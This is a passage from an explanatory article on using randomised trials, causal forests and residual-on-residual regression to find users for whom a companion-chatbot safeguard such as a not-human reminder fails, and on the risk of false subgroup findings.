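# Finding the users an AI safeguard fails with causal forests, and the risk of false subgroup findings

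## Why a safeguard that works on average may fail some users

A safeguard, which some researchers call a "mitigation", is a change to a deployed AI system that is meant to protect its users. It might be a reminder that the user is talking to software, a warning before a risky answer, or a version of the model that flatters less. To learn whether a safeguard works, a company can run a randomised trial, in which it gives the safeguard to randomly chosen users and compares their average harm with that of the users who didn't get it. But users differ, and a safeguard that lowers harm on average may do nothing for some of them and hurt others.

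An argument along these lines has already started over the reminders, required by law in several American states, that a companion chatbot is not human. A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that keeps up a personal relationship with its user across many sessions.

### The reminder laws

New York's rule, in force since November 5, 2025 according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), covers users of every age. The statute, as given in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), requires operators to tell users at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough), and at least every three hours while it continues, that they are not communicating with a human. Under the definitions in *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), from the AI legislation archive AGORA, the rule applies only to systems that do all three of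 the following: remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about feelings, and sustain a dialogue about the user's personal life. Customer-service bots and tools sold mainly for research or technical help are excluded. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's SB 243 sets different rules for adults and minors. The law, which TechInformed reports took effect on January 1, 2026, requires an operator to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. Under the enacted text in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), operators must give the three-hourly reminder, which in California must also suggest a break, only to users they know are minors. An adult in California can therefore talk all day to an obviously artificial companion without seeing a reminder, while an adult in New York must get one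 at the start and another every three hours.

SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, deletes California's provisions on known minors. From July 1, 2027, operators must instead notify children that they are dealing with an AI and repeat the notice "periodically" during long interactions. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets no interval for the reminders and no date for the deletion. Most Californian bills take effect on the January 1 after signing, so minors may have no scheduled reminder for the first half of 2027 unless another law supplies one. From 2029, large operators will also need an outside child-safety audit, and the auditor must document how the operator tested whether its protective measures work. The provision does not require separate results for different kinds of children.

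Other states have followed, and by September 2026 twelve states had companion chatbot laws (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). All twelve require operators to disclose that the user is dealing with an AI, some only at the start and others repeatedly.

### A dispute about a subgroup

In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York legislator Alex Bores argued for reminding users that they are talking to an AI. He said that users know this but start to treat the AI as a human anyway, and that a reminder interrupts the attachment while it is forming.

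Two researchers disputed this in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Linnea Laestadius works on public health at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo works on media and technology at Michigan State University. They argue, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, that people with a strong attachment to a chatbot already know what it is, so a reminder gives them no new information, and that knowing has not prevented the attachment. A reminder may even deepen the bond, because many people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them, and confiding in it makes them feel closer to it. It may also hurt a lonely person to be reminded that their one source of support is not a person.

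Campos-Castillo repeated the argument in an interview with Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, and warned that reminders might push some vulnerable users towards suicidal thoughts, out of a wish to join the chatbot in its own reality. The support for this is thin. It comes from what a few teenagers wrote before they died, and Campos-Castillo grants that outside stress and mental health struggles may have driven both their chatbot use and their wish to leave. (The interview also has New York's notice stating that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". The enacted section contains no such requirement.)

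The claim about lonely users is a hypothesis about a subgroup, not a trial result. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo allow that reminders may be useful in some contexts, but fear that they will distress people who are already isolated. Testing this would require randomly assigning isolated users to receive reminders or not, then comparing how many in each group became distressed. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also ask for more research on when to send reminders and when to pause them.

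That research matters because two plausible accounts of vulnerable users lead to opposite designs. In *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*, Frei and Sparzynski (2025), two doctoral researchers in law, worried like Laestadius and Campos-Castillo that disclosure can backfire, in their case because it can raise trust and self-disclosure among socially anxious users. They asked lawmakers to consider requiring reminders only during emotional or intimate conversations, instead of on a fixed schedule. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to do the most damage in those same conversations.

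### Potential outcomes and random assignment

Statisticians have a precise way of writing down what such a trial would measure. Suppose the harm of interest is having at least one harmful conversation within 28 days. Write Y = 1 for a user who has one and Y = 0 for a user who does not. Each user i then has two potential outcomes: Yᵢ(1), what would happen to this user with the safeguard, and Yᵢ(0), what would happen without it. The effect of the safeguard on that one person is the difference:

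Δᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

The safeguard's effect on a user equals −1 if it prevents the harm, 0 if it makes no difference and +1 if it causes the harm. Negative effects are good because the outcome counts harm.

Nobody observes Δᵢ, because a user either gets the safeguard (Wᵢ = 1) or does not (Wᵢ = 0), and the company sees only the matching outcome, Yᵢ = Yᵢ(Wᵢ). This equation relies on the assumption that one person's treatment does not affect other people's outcomes, as Sverdrup, Petukhova and Wager (2024) point out in *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry*. In their example, a patient breaks the assumption by learning something in therapy and passing it on in a support group. A chatbot user who sends a friend a screenshot of a warning would break it in the same way.

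Individual effects are out of reach, but their average is not. The average treatment effect, or ATE, is

τ = E[Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

where E stands for the average over the whole population of users. In words, it is the rate of harm if everyone had the safeguard, minus the rate if no one had it.

Random assignment makes this quantity measurable. When a coin toss decides who gets the safeguard, the toss has nothing to do with what either potential outcome would be:

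(Yᵢ(0), Yᵢ(1)) is independent of Wᵢ

The users with the safeguard are then a fair sample of all users, so their rate of harm estimates E[Yᵢ(1)], the rate that would hold if everyone had it. The users without it are a fair sample too, and their rate estimates E[Yᵢ(0)]. Subtract one from the other and the result is an unbiased estimate of the ATE:

τ = E[Yᵢ | Wᵢ = 1] − E[Yᵢ | Wᵢ = 0]

If the company let users choose whether to switch the safeguard on, comparing those who did with those who didn't could make an effective safeguard look useless or even harmful. Worried users would be more likely to switch it on, and they may well have more harmful conversations anyway.

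### From the average to kinds of user

Between the one average and the invisible individual effects there is a middle level. A covariate is a trait that the company records before the trial begins, such as age band or past hours of use. "Before" matters here. A loneliness score from the third week of a trial of reminders is no good as a covariate, since the reminders may have changed it. Collect a user's covariates in a list Xᵢ. The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is the average effect among users who share the same list x:

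τ(x) = E[Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0) | Xᵢ = x]

For x = (aged 18 to 24, over three hours a day, lives alone), τ(x) is the change in the rate of harm that the safeguard causes among people of that description. Random assignment works inside each description just as it works overall, because the coin ignores covariates along with everything else. And the ATE is the average of the CATEs, with each kind of user weighted by its numbers:

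τ = E[τ(Xᵢ)]

Researchers call an effect heterogeneous when τ(x) really varies from one kind of user to another. The hypothesis about isolated users is that τ(x) is above zero when x describes an isolated person, whatever the ATE is.

Something like this seems to have happened in psychiatry. Sverdrup and colleagues describe research on whether admitting suicidal patients to hospital from the emergency department prevents later suicidal behaviour. Numerous observational studies and two small experiments detected no average effect. A later study looked at CATEs and found that admission helped one set of patients and harmed another, so the near-zero average was a poor guide to how admission affected a given kind of patient. That study was also observational. Clinicians decided whom to admit, so its result depends on the assumption that the patients' recorded traits account for those decisions.

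### One average, two worlds

In a hypothetical trial of 40,000 users, a random half get a safeguard, and the outcome is whether a user has at least one harmful conversation in 28 days. This happens to 10% of users without the safeguard (2,000 of 20,000) and 8% of users with it (1,600 of 20,000). The estimated average treatment effect (ATE) is −2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.29. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.6 to −1.4, so by ordinary standards the safeguard is a clear success.

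Two different situations could produce an average effect of −2 percentage points. In World A, the conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is −2 points for every kind of user. In World B, the safeguard raises the rate of harm from 10% to 12% for a group of 2,000 users, 5% of the total, and everyone else does slightly better than in World A.

| Users | Rate without the safeguard | Rate with it, World A | Rate with it, World B |
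|---|---|---|---|
| The group (2,000) | 10% | 8% | 12% |
| The rest (38,000) | 10% | 8% | 7.8% |
| All (40,000) | 10% | 8% | 8% |

The bottom row is the same in both worlds because 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × (−2.2) is about −2. In World B, about 1,000 members of the group get the safeguard, and 120 of them have a harmful conversation, compared with 100 without it. Another 1,480 of the other 19,000 users with the safeguard also have one, which brings the total to 1,600, as in World A. The standard error is also the same. A bigger trial would not help the company tell the worlds apart by their average effect. With four million users, the standard error would fall to 0.03, but the ATE would still be −2 points in both worlds.

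Even in World A, the safeguard can affect individual users differently. Because the outcome is yes or no, no individual can have an effect of −2 points. The overall rates are equally compatible with a safeguard that prevents harm for 2% of users and causes it for none, and with one that prevents harm for 10% and causes it for 8%. No trial of this design can distinguish these cases, because that would require observing both potential outcomes for the same person. A trial can still detect harm concentrated in a kind of user that the covariates describe.

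The company does not know which trait identifies the group in World B. If it did, it could compare the members who got the safeguard with those who did not. It also cannot check every possible description, because even twenty yes-or-no covariates yield 1,048,576 different profiles, about 26 for every user in the trial. Nearly all the profiles are therefore empty, and most of the others hold a single person.

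In either world, the wrong conclusion harms 40 more people than a better analysis would. If the company is in World B, misses the group and gives the safeguard to all 40,000 users, 240 members of the group have a harmful conversation instead of 200. If it is in World A, wrongly concludes that a set of 2,000 users is at risk and withholds the safeguard from them, 200 of those users have a harmful conversation instead of 160.

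The company doesn't know which world it is in. It therefore needs a way to find the group in World B without being told which traits to look at, and a way to avoid reporting a false group in World A, where a search through enough traits will turn up some set of users who did worse with the safeguard by luck alone.

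## What it means for a safeguard to fail in a subgroup

If the company's analysts found the group in World B, they might report that the safeguard "fails" for these 2,000 users. That could mean four things, each of which needs different evidence. The safeguard may raise these users' risk of harm, leave it unchanged, or lower it by less than it lowers other people's. Or it may work as well for them as for anyone but still leave them at high risk because they started there.

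| Claim about the group | Evidence that would support it | The group in World B |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard does harm | The interval for the group's effect lies wholly above zero | +2.0 points (−0.7 to 4.7): weak support |
| It does nothing | The interval lies wholly inside a narrow margin around zero | The same interval: far too wide |
| It works less well than for others | The interval for the difference in effects excludes zero | 4.2 points (1.4 to 7.0): good support |
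| It works normally, but much risk remains | A normal effect, with a high rate of harm among members who have the safeguard | 12% still come to harm, but the effect is not normal |

These are 95% confidence intervals, and they are valid only if the company named the group before looking at the results. A group found by searching the results requires stricter tests.

### Doing harm and working less well

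To find out whether the safeguard does harm in the group, the company needs only the group's own data. The rate of harm is 12% among the 1,000 or so members with the safeguard and 10% among the 1,000 without it, so the estimated effect is +2 points. Its standard error is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0140, or 1.40 points

The estimate is therefore 1.4 standard errors from zero (z = 1.4). If the safeguard had no effect on these users, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 15% of the time.

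To find out whether the safeguard works less well in the group, the company has to bring in the other 38,000 users, for whom the effect is −2.2 points with a standard error of 0.29. Altman and Bland (2003), in *Interaction revisited*, call this kind of comparison, for instance between two age groups in a trial, a test of interaction. It divides the difference between the two effects by the standard error of that difference:

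z = (2 − (−2.2)) / √(1.40² + 0.29²) = 4.2 / 1.43 ≈ 2.9

Chance would produce a difference this large only about 0.3% of the time. The second result is much stronger because +2 is further from −2.2 than from zero, while the standard error hardly grows because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small group. The company has good evidence that the safeguard works less well in this group, but weak evidence that it does harm there. This affects what the company does next, because a less effective safeguard may still be better than none, and the interval for the group's effect includes a reduction of up to 0.7 points.

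To support the claim that the safeguard does nothing in a subgroup, the company would first have to decide which effects are too small to matter, such as anything within half a percentage point of zero, and then show that the whole confidence interval lies inside that margin. At a 10% rate of harm, this would take a subgroup of about 55,000 users, more than the entire trial, even if the estimated effect were exactly zero.

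A subgroup has high remaining risk if its rate of harm with the safeguard in place, E[Yᵢ(1) | Xᵢ = x], is above the level the company is willing to tolerate. The company can estimate this rate from the members of the subgroup who got the safeguard. If the rate is too high even though the safeguard's effect is typical, these users need something in addition to the safeguard.

### Why a non-significant effect is not evidence of failure

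A safeguard can work in a group even when its measured effect there is not statistically significant. In World A, the safeguard lowers the rate of harm by 2 points for everyone. In a group of 2,000, the standard error is 1.28 points, so a test detects the effect only about 35% of the time. An analyst who tested each group separately and treated every non-significant result as a failure would wrongly list roughly two thirds of groups this size.

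*Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis* (Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher, 2026) gives a similar example with an invented trial of a blood-pressure drug. Among the 500 participants aged 50 or over, the drug multiplies the risk of death by 0.73, a significant reduction. Among the 260 younger participants it multiplies the risk by 0.71, which is slightly better, but the interval is wider and includes 1, which would mean no effect. Someone who read only these significance tests would conclude that the drug works in older patients and not in younger ones. But the interaction test gives a p-value of 0.89, so there is no sign of a difference between the age groups.

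Most trials are too small for interaction tests to detect subgroup differences reliably. If the safeguard did nothing for the 2,000 users in the group and lowered the rate by about 2.1 points for everyone else, the test would detect the difference only about a third of the time. Godolphin and colleagues note that some researchers therefore raise the significance threshold from 5% to 10%, and say that researchers should agree on this in advance.

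### Absolute and relative effects

Whether a safeguard works "less well" for some users can also depend on the scale used to measure its effect. Suppose a safeguard halves everyone's risk, so users who start at 20% go down to 10% and users who start at 2% go down to 1%. On the absolute scale, which subtracts one risk from the other, the safeguard works less well for the second group, because their risk falls by 1 percentage point rather than 10. On the relative scale, which divides one risk by the other, it works equally well for both groups, with a risk ratio of 0.5.

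A treatment can reduce risk by the same proportion in two groups but prevent far more harm in one of them. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with published data on drugs that lower blood pressure to prevent strokes. The risk ratio was 0.6 both for patients at moderate risk (about 20% over five years) and for patients at mild risk (about 1.5%), but the drugs prevented 80 strokes per 1,000 patients in the first group and 6 per 1,000 in the second.

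*Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (Kowall, Stang and Rathmann, 2025) explains that when there is no interaction on one of these scales, there must be one on the other, unless the treatment does nothing or the groups start at the same risk. Using a standard regression model does not remove the need to choose a scale. *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials* (Philipona, Mainetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical, very large trial of a treatment that halves every patient's risk, with starting risks from 1% to 99%. A logistic regression with one constant treatment effect fits such data badly. It predicts the largest absolute benefit for patients at medium risk and hardly any for those at the highest risk, who actually benefit most.

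Whether the safeguard harms or helps a group does not depend on the scale, though. If the safeguard raises a group's risk, the risk difference is above zero and the risk ratio is above one. In World B, the risk ratio is 1.2 for the group and 0.78 for everyone else, so both scales show that the safeguard harms the group and helps everyone else. The claim that a safeguard works less well for one group than for others does depend on the scale, so a company that makes this claim should name the scale it used.

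The absolute scale is the right one for counting how many people a safeguard protects. Kowall and colleagues prefer it for public health but recommend that researchers report both scales. The relative scale is more useful to an engineer looking for a defect. If a safeguard halves the risk for low-risk users, it may not need repair, even if the absolute reduction is small.

A causal forest is an ensemble of decision trees that splits users where their estimated effects differ, and the standard version looks for absolute differences. If a safeguard halves everyone's risk, the forest would correctly detect that the effect τ(x) varies, and it would pick out low-risk users as those who benefit least. It would be a mistake to read this as a list of users the safeguard fails, since it halves their risk too.

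In *Targeting relative risk heterogeneity with causal forests*, Shirvaikar, Storås and colleagues (2023) built a variant of the causal forest that looks for relative differences instead of absolute ones. They point out that a standard forest treats a fall in risk from 40% to 10% as ten times as important as a fall from 4% to 1%, so high-risk people dominate the search. For every possible split, their method fits a Poisson regression, in which effects multiply the risk instead of adding to it, and chooses the split where the relative effect differs most clearly.

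In simulated randomised trials with real heterogeneity, the variant detected it more often than the standard forest, by 5.2 percentage points on average. With 10,000 people and moderate heterogeneity, the variant detected it in 78% of trials, compared with 63% for the standard forest. The comparison somewhat favoured the variant because the simulated effects were designed to vary on the relative scale.

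The results on real data were weaker. Shirvaikar and colleagues applied both forests to LEADER, a trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide, using the five outcomes (out of thirty) for which patients' starting risks varied most. The standard forest found no significant heterogeneity in any of them. The relative forest found it in one, heart failure or death, with a p-value of 0.027. They did not correct for testing five outcomes. Multiplying the p-value by five, the simplest correction, gives about 0.14, so this is not much evidence of a real difference.

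Ge and Díaz (2026), in *Orthogonal machine learning for conditional odds and risk ratios*, show how to estimate relative effects without a special forest. They compute an adjusted outcome for each person so that its average among similar people equals the risk ratio for those people. Any machine-learning method can then predict the adjusted outcome from the covariates. In simulations, their estimators had less bias and error than standard regression models when the data were complex, though simple models did well in very simple settings.

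Researchers disagree about whether relative or absolute effects vary less between populations. Shirvaikar and colleagues cite several reviews in which relative effects varied less. *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations* (2022) disputes the common claim that absolute effects vary more. It notes that the evidence may reflect differences in the power of the tests, and argues that the theoretical case depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. A company can at least avoid picking the scale that gives the result it wants by choosing one before the analysis. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* advises this, and recommends the measure that researchers expect to vary least across subgroups.

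### The share of users made worse off

A CATE, like the ATE in World A, can hide opposite effects on individual users. Suppose that 10% of a group come to harm with the safeguard and 10% without it. The safeguard may have affected nobody, or it may have protected some members and harmed just as many others. Write c for the percentage of members whom the safeguard harms, meaning those who come to harm with it and would have been fine without it. Every member then falls into one of four cells:

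| | Harm with the safeguard | No harm with it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm without it** | 10 − c | c | 10 |
| **No harm without it** | c | 90 − c | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The trial measures only the totals. The bottom row comes from the members with the safeguard, and the right-hand column comes from those without it. The four inner cells must add up to these totals, and they can do so with any value of c from 0 to 10.

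Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls this quantity the fraction negatively affected. When the outcome counts harm, with a rate of p₁ with the safeguard and p₀ without it, the limits are

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ fraction negatively affected ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

In World B, the safeguard harms between 2% and 12% of the group. Narrowing this range to a single number takes stronger assumptions than estimating an average effect does, as Shahn and Madigan (2025) point out in *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study*. Looking at a narrower group doesn't help, because a CATE still compares two averages, as Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) note in *Path-specific harm decomposition*.

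The company can use covariates to tighten the limits for the whole population by calculating limits for each kind of user and then averaging them. Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, proved that the right division of users into at most four sets gives the tightest possible limits. In World B, as in World A, the overall rates allow anything from 0% to 8%. Once the company knows about the group, the lower limit rises to 5% of 2%, or 0.1%, which is 40 of the 40,000 users. The upper limit stays at 8%, as it nearly always will for a rare harm, because it can fall only if the covariates pick out users whose two rates add up to more than 100%. The company can therefore use a search for failing groups to prove that a safeguard harms some people, but seldom to prove that it harms only a few.

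Kallus found such a case in a French trial of job counselling, where the outcome was finding work within six months. Moving people from private to public counselling would have had a slightly positive average effect. The results without covariates were compatible with nobody being harmed, but including covariates raised the lower limit on the share of people harmed above zero, even after allowing for sampling error. The change would therefore have kept some people from finding work in that time.

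Some researchers think companies and doctors should not decide by counting the individuals harmed. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) constructed an example with three options for tuberculosis and six possible outcomes, from death to a full cure. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics harm at most half of the patients. Compared with strong antibiotics, weak ones also harm at most half. But compared with no treatment, weak antibiotics harm at least two thirds. A doctor who picked the less harmful option at each step would end up with weak antibiotics, which do worse than no treatment by the same standard. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average outcomes instead, because the count ignores how much worse off each patient is.

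Their example needs more than two outcomes, because when the outcome is yes or no, the share harmed minus the share protected is exactly the CATE, and ranking safeguards by it cannot produce a cycle. The CATE is the better guide for a company choosing a safeguard for a given kind of user. If the lower limit on the fraction negatively affected is high, that is a reason to look for covariates that distinguish the users who are harmed from those who are protected.

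### Traits recorded after assignment

All of this assumes that the company defines its groups by traits recorded before the trial. Groups based on what users did during the trial can produce failures out of nothing. Suppose that a reminder has no effect on anyone's risk of harm, but makes some heavy users spend less time with the chatbot. Each arm of the trial has 1,000 users. In each, 200 are compulsive users with a 30% risk, who use the chatbot heavily whatever happens. Another 200 have a 10% risk and use it heavily unless they get the reminder. The remaining 600 are light users with a 5% risk. An analyst who groups them by hours of use during the trial will see this:

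| Use during the trial | Harm without the reminder | Harm with the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 80 of 400 (20%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Light | 30 of 600 (5%) | 50 of 800 (6.25%) |
| All | 110 of 1,000 (11%) | 110 of 1,000 (11%) |

The reminder seems to harm both heavy and light users, although the totals show no net harm. It moved 200 medium-risk users from the heavy group to the light group, which left only compulsive users in the heavy group and raised the average risk in the light group. Random assignment makes the two arms comparable as a whole, but "heavy users during the trial" are different sorts of people in each arm. Grouping users by their hours of use in the month before the trial would avoid this problem.

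The mistake is common enough that reviewers look for it. *Subgroup Analysis of Trials Is Rarely Easy (SATIRE)*, a protocol for a review of published trials, includes a check on whether each subgroup is defined by a baseline trait or by something that happened after randomisation. The mistake is easy to make with chatbots because some safeguards appear only when a user says something risky, so the group "users who saw the warning" exists in only one arm. The company can avoid this by also recording when the warning would first have appeared for users without the safeguard.

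### Markers and causes

Even a proper baseline trait may identify the users a safeguard fails without being the reason it fails them. Suppose a written reminder does nothing for people who talk to the chatbot by voice, and most users under 25 do so. If the company has recorded age but not voice use, a causal forest will show that the reminder works badly for younger users. That description is correct, and it would help the company predict which users the reminder will fail. But if the company dropped the reminder for everyone under 25, the young people who type would lose a safeguard that works for them. Reading the reminder aloud would solve the problem for voice users of any age.

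The trial alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because the company randomized the reminder but not people's ages. Kowall and colleagues call an effect that varies between groups "effect modification" and the combined effect of two factors "interaction". Despite its name, an interaction test on age shows only effect modification. Godolphin and colleagues give the same warning about an invented set of ten drug trials. The drug works clearly better in the high-dose trials than in the low-dose ones, but the trials may differ in other ways that explain the gap.

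### Errors in measuring harm

A group can also appear to fail because the company measures its harm badly. No one can read the conversations of 40,000 users, so a company is likely to use an automated classifier, a model that flags harmful conversations. Say that it correctly flags a share s of the users who come to harm, and wrongly flags a share f of those who don't. If the true rate of harm is p, the company will see a rate of

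s × p + f × (1 − p)

and, if the classifier makes the same errors in both arms, it will see an effect of (s − f) × τ instead of τ.

Suppose the safeguard lowers harm from 10% to 8% for everyone. For speakers of the dialect the classifier handles best, its sensitivity s is 90% and its false positive rate f is 2%, so the company sees an effect of −1.8 points. For speakers of another dialect, s is 60% and f is 10%, so the company sees an effect of −1.0 points. The safeguard seems to work little more than half as well for the second group, although it works equally well for both. Using risk ratios doesn't fix this, because the apparent ratios are 0.84 and 0.93, while the true ratio is 0.8 in both groups.

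As long as the classifier's error rates are the same in both arms, they can shrink an effect but cannot reverse it (unless the classifier is worse than guessing). But a safeguard often changes the text that the classifier reads. For example, a warning that mentions self-harm might cause false positives in a language the classifier handles poorly. If this raised f from 10% to 13% for users in the second group, their apparent rate of harm would be 15% without the safeguard and 16.8% with it. The safeguard would appear to increase harm by 1.8 points when it actually prevents harm.

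A larger trial would make this false result look more certain, and repeating the analysis on new users would reproduce it, because the same classifier would make the same mistakes. The company needs people who know each dialect or language to read a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations from both arms, without knowing who had the safeguard. It can then estimate s and f for each group in each arm, and correct the effects before comparing them.

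## Residual-on-residual regression and what orthogonality protects against

So far the company has estimated effects by subtracting the average outcome without the safeguard from the average outcome with it. This works well for 40,000 users but badly for a handful, because in a small group the users who got the safeguard can, by chance, be mostly people who were already at high risk. A search for failing groups has to examine many small groups. Residual-on-residual regression, which the econometrician Peter Robinson published in 1988, corrects for part of this chance imbalance by first subtracting what the company could have predicted about each user.

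Suppose a company has four heavy users and four light users, and the outcome is the number of harmful conversations each user has in a month. Without the safeguard, a heavy user has 6 and a light user has 2. The safeguard prevents two of these conversations per user, so the true effect is −2. The company picks four of the eight users at random to get the safeguard, so each user's propensity (the probability of getting it) is 0.5. By chance, it picks three heavy users and one light user.

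The outcomes are then 4, 4, 4 and 0 with the safeguard, and 6, 2, 2 and 2 without it. Both sets average 3, so the raw difference in means is 0 and the safeguard appears to have no effect.

There are 70 ways to pick four users out of eight. The raw difference is −2 in 36 of them, 0 in 16, −4 in 16, +2 in one and −6 in one. The average over all 70 is −2, so the raw difference is unbiased, but it misses by 2 or more nearly half the time.

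### Robinson's regression

Write μ₀(x) for the expected outcome, without the safeguard, of users with covariates x. A user's outcome is then

Y = μ₀(X) + W τ(X) + ε

where ε is the part that neither the covariates nor the assignment can predict. The method needs two other quantities, which statisticians call nuisance functions because the analyst has to estimate them on the way to the effect. One is the propensity e(x). The other is m(x), the expected outcome of users with covariates x whether or not they have the safeguard. Since a share e(x) of these users have it,

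m(x) = μ₀(x) + e(x) τ(x)

Substituting this into the first equation removes μ₀:

Y = m(X) + τ(X) (W − e(X)) + ε

Now move m(X) to the left. What remains of the outcome, Y − m(X), equals the effect times what remains of the assignment, W − e(X), plus noise. These remainders are the residuals. If the effect is the same for all the users under study, the relation between them is a straight line through the origin with slope τ. Least squares picks the slope that minimises Σ[(Y − m) − τ(W − e)]². Setting the derivative to zero gives Σ(W − e)[(Y − m) − τ(W − e)] = 0, and therefore

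τ̂ = Σ(W − e)(Y − m) / Σ(W − e)²

In the example, m is 5 for heavy users (halfway between 6 and 4) and 1 for light users.

| Users | Y | m | Y − m | W − e | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heavy, with the safeguard | 4 | 5 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 each |
| 1 light, with the safeguard | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 heavy, without it | 6 | 5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 light, without it | 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 each |

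The eight products add up to −4 and the eight values of (W − e)² add up to 2, so the estimate is −2. All 70 assignments give this answer because the example contains no noise. In real data the noise ε remains, and the regression removes only the chance error that the covariates could have predicted.

Economists had long known a linear version of this. In an ordinary linear model, regressing residuals on residuals gives exactly the same coefficient as including the covariates in the regression (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*). Robinson's version allows m and e to have any shape, so an analyst can now estimate them with machine learning.

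### The R-learner

Nie and Wager (2017), in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, extended the idea from a single effect to the whole function τ(x). Their method, the R-learner, has two steps. The analyst first fits m̂ and ê with whatever method predicts best, and then looks for the function τ that minimises

(1/n) Σ [(Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ)) − (Wᵢ − ê(Xᵢ)) τ(Xᵢ)]² + a penalty for complexity

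*Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) gives an equivalent recipe, which is to divide each user's outcome residual by their assignment residual and then predict that ratio from the covariates, weighting each user by (W − e)². In the eight-user example, every ratio is −2. The ratios are much noisier when the outcome is yes-or-no. In World A, where m is 9% and e is 0.5, each user's ratio is either ±1.82 or ±0.18, while the average the company is looking for is −0.02.

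One way to estimate the safeguard's effect is to fit one model to users with the safeguard and another to users without it, then subtract their predictions. Nie and Wager warn against doing this with methods such as the lasso, a linear regression that shrinks coefficients towards zero. The two lassos shrink their coefficients separately, so their difference can vary between users even when the safeguard has no effect. The R-learner applies its penalty to τ itself, so it favours a simple effect unless the data strongly support a more complex one.

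Nie and Wager tested the R-learner on data from a trial of phone calls urging people to vote. The calls had had no detectable effect, so they added an artificial effect that depended on age and past voting, which let them check each estimate against the truth. With 100,000 people for training, a lasso estimate of τ had a mean squared error of 0.00047. Boosting, a more flexible method that adds up many small trees, had an error of 0.00123. The R-learner's loss, measured on people held out from training, was also lower for the lasso, but only slightly (0.1781 against 0.1783), because most of the loss comes from the unpredictability of voting. A company that compares models this way should expect the better one to have only a slightly lower loss.

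### Orthogonality

The company has to estimate m, and machine-learning methods make systematic errors when they do this. They pull predictions towards the average to avoid fitting noise, so they tend to predict too little harm for heavy users and too much for light ones. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) calls the error this can cause in the estimated effect "regularization bias". Its remedy is orthogonality, which means that small errors in the nuisance functions have no first-order influence on the estimate.

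Without this property, a prediction error can carry over in full to the estimated effect. Suppose the analyst predicts each user's outcome without the safeguard, subtracts the prediction from the actual outcome, and regresses the difference on W instead of W − e. This amounts to averaging Y − μ̂₀ among the users who have the safeguard. If the predictions equal the true values of 6 and 2, the estimate is −2. If they are too high by 1 for everyone, the estimate is −3. Robinson's regression still gives −2 when m̂ is too high by 1 for everyone, because the error lowers the products for the four users with the safeguard and raises them by the same amount for the other four.

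To see how this works in general, write a(x) for the error in m̂(x) and b(x) for the error in ê(x), and suppose the effect is constant. In a large sample, the top of Robinson's formula approaches

E[(W − e − b)(τ(W − e) + ε − a)] = τE[e(1 − e)] + E[ab]

because W − e averages zero among users with the same covariates. The bottom approaches E[e(1 − e)] + E[b²]. Dividing and subtracting τ gives the bias:

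bias = (E[ab] − τE[b²]) / (E[e(1 − e)] + E[b²])

The bias depends on the two errors only through a times b and b squared, so if the company halves both errors, the bias falls to about a quarter.

This also determines how accurate the predictions must be. Sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the bias must shrink faster for confidence intervals to be valid. It does if each nuisance error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), which means more than halving when the number of users grows sixteenfold. Nie and Wager proved that under this condition and some others, one version of the R-learner has the same error bound as it would if the analyst knew m and e exactly. Ahrens and colleagues caution that no known method achieves this rate for a function of many covariates without some simplifying structure, and that many published guarantees do not cover standard software with its default settings.

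### Cross-fitting

The bias formula assumes that the error in a user's prediction is unrelated to that user's own outcome. This fails if the analyst trains the model on the same people it makes predictions for. Suppose the analyst in the eight-user example replaces the values of 5 and 1 with averages taken from the eight users themselves. The heavy users' average is 4.5, because three of the four have the safeguard, and the light users' average is 1.5. The regression then gives −1.5 instead of −2. The average estimate over all 70 assignments is about −1.7, so the bias isn't specific to this assignment. A model flexible enough to memorise every outcome would leave no residuals, and the estimated effect would be zero.

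Cross-fitting prevents this by predicting each user's values with a model trained on other users. With 40,000 users and five folds, the analyst would

1. split the users at random into five sets of 8,000;
2. train the models for m and e on four of the sets (32,000 users) and predict the values for the fifth;
3. repeat this until every set has had its turn;
4. put all 40,000 pairs of residuals into one regression.

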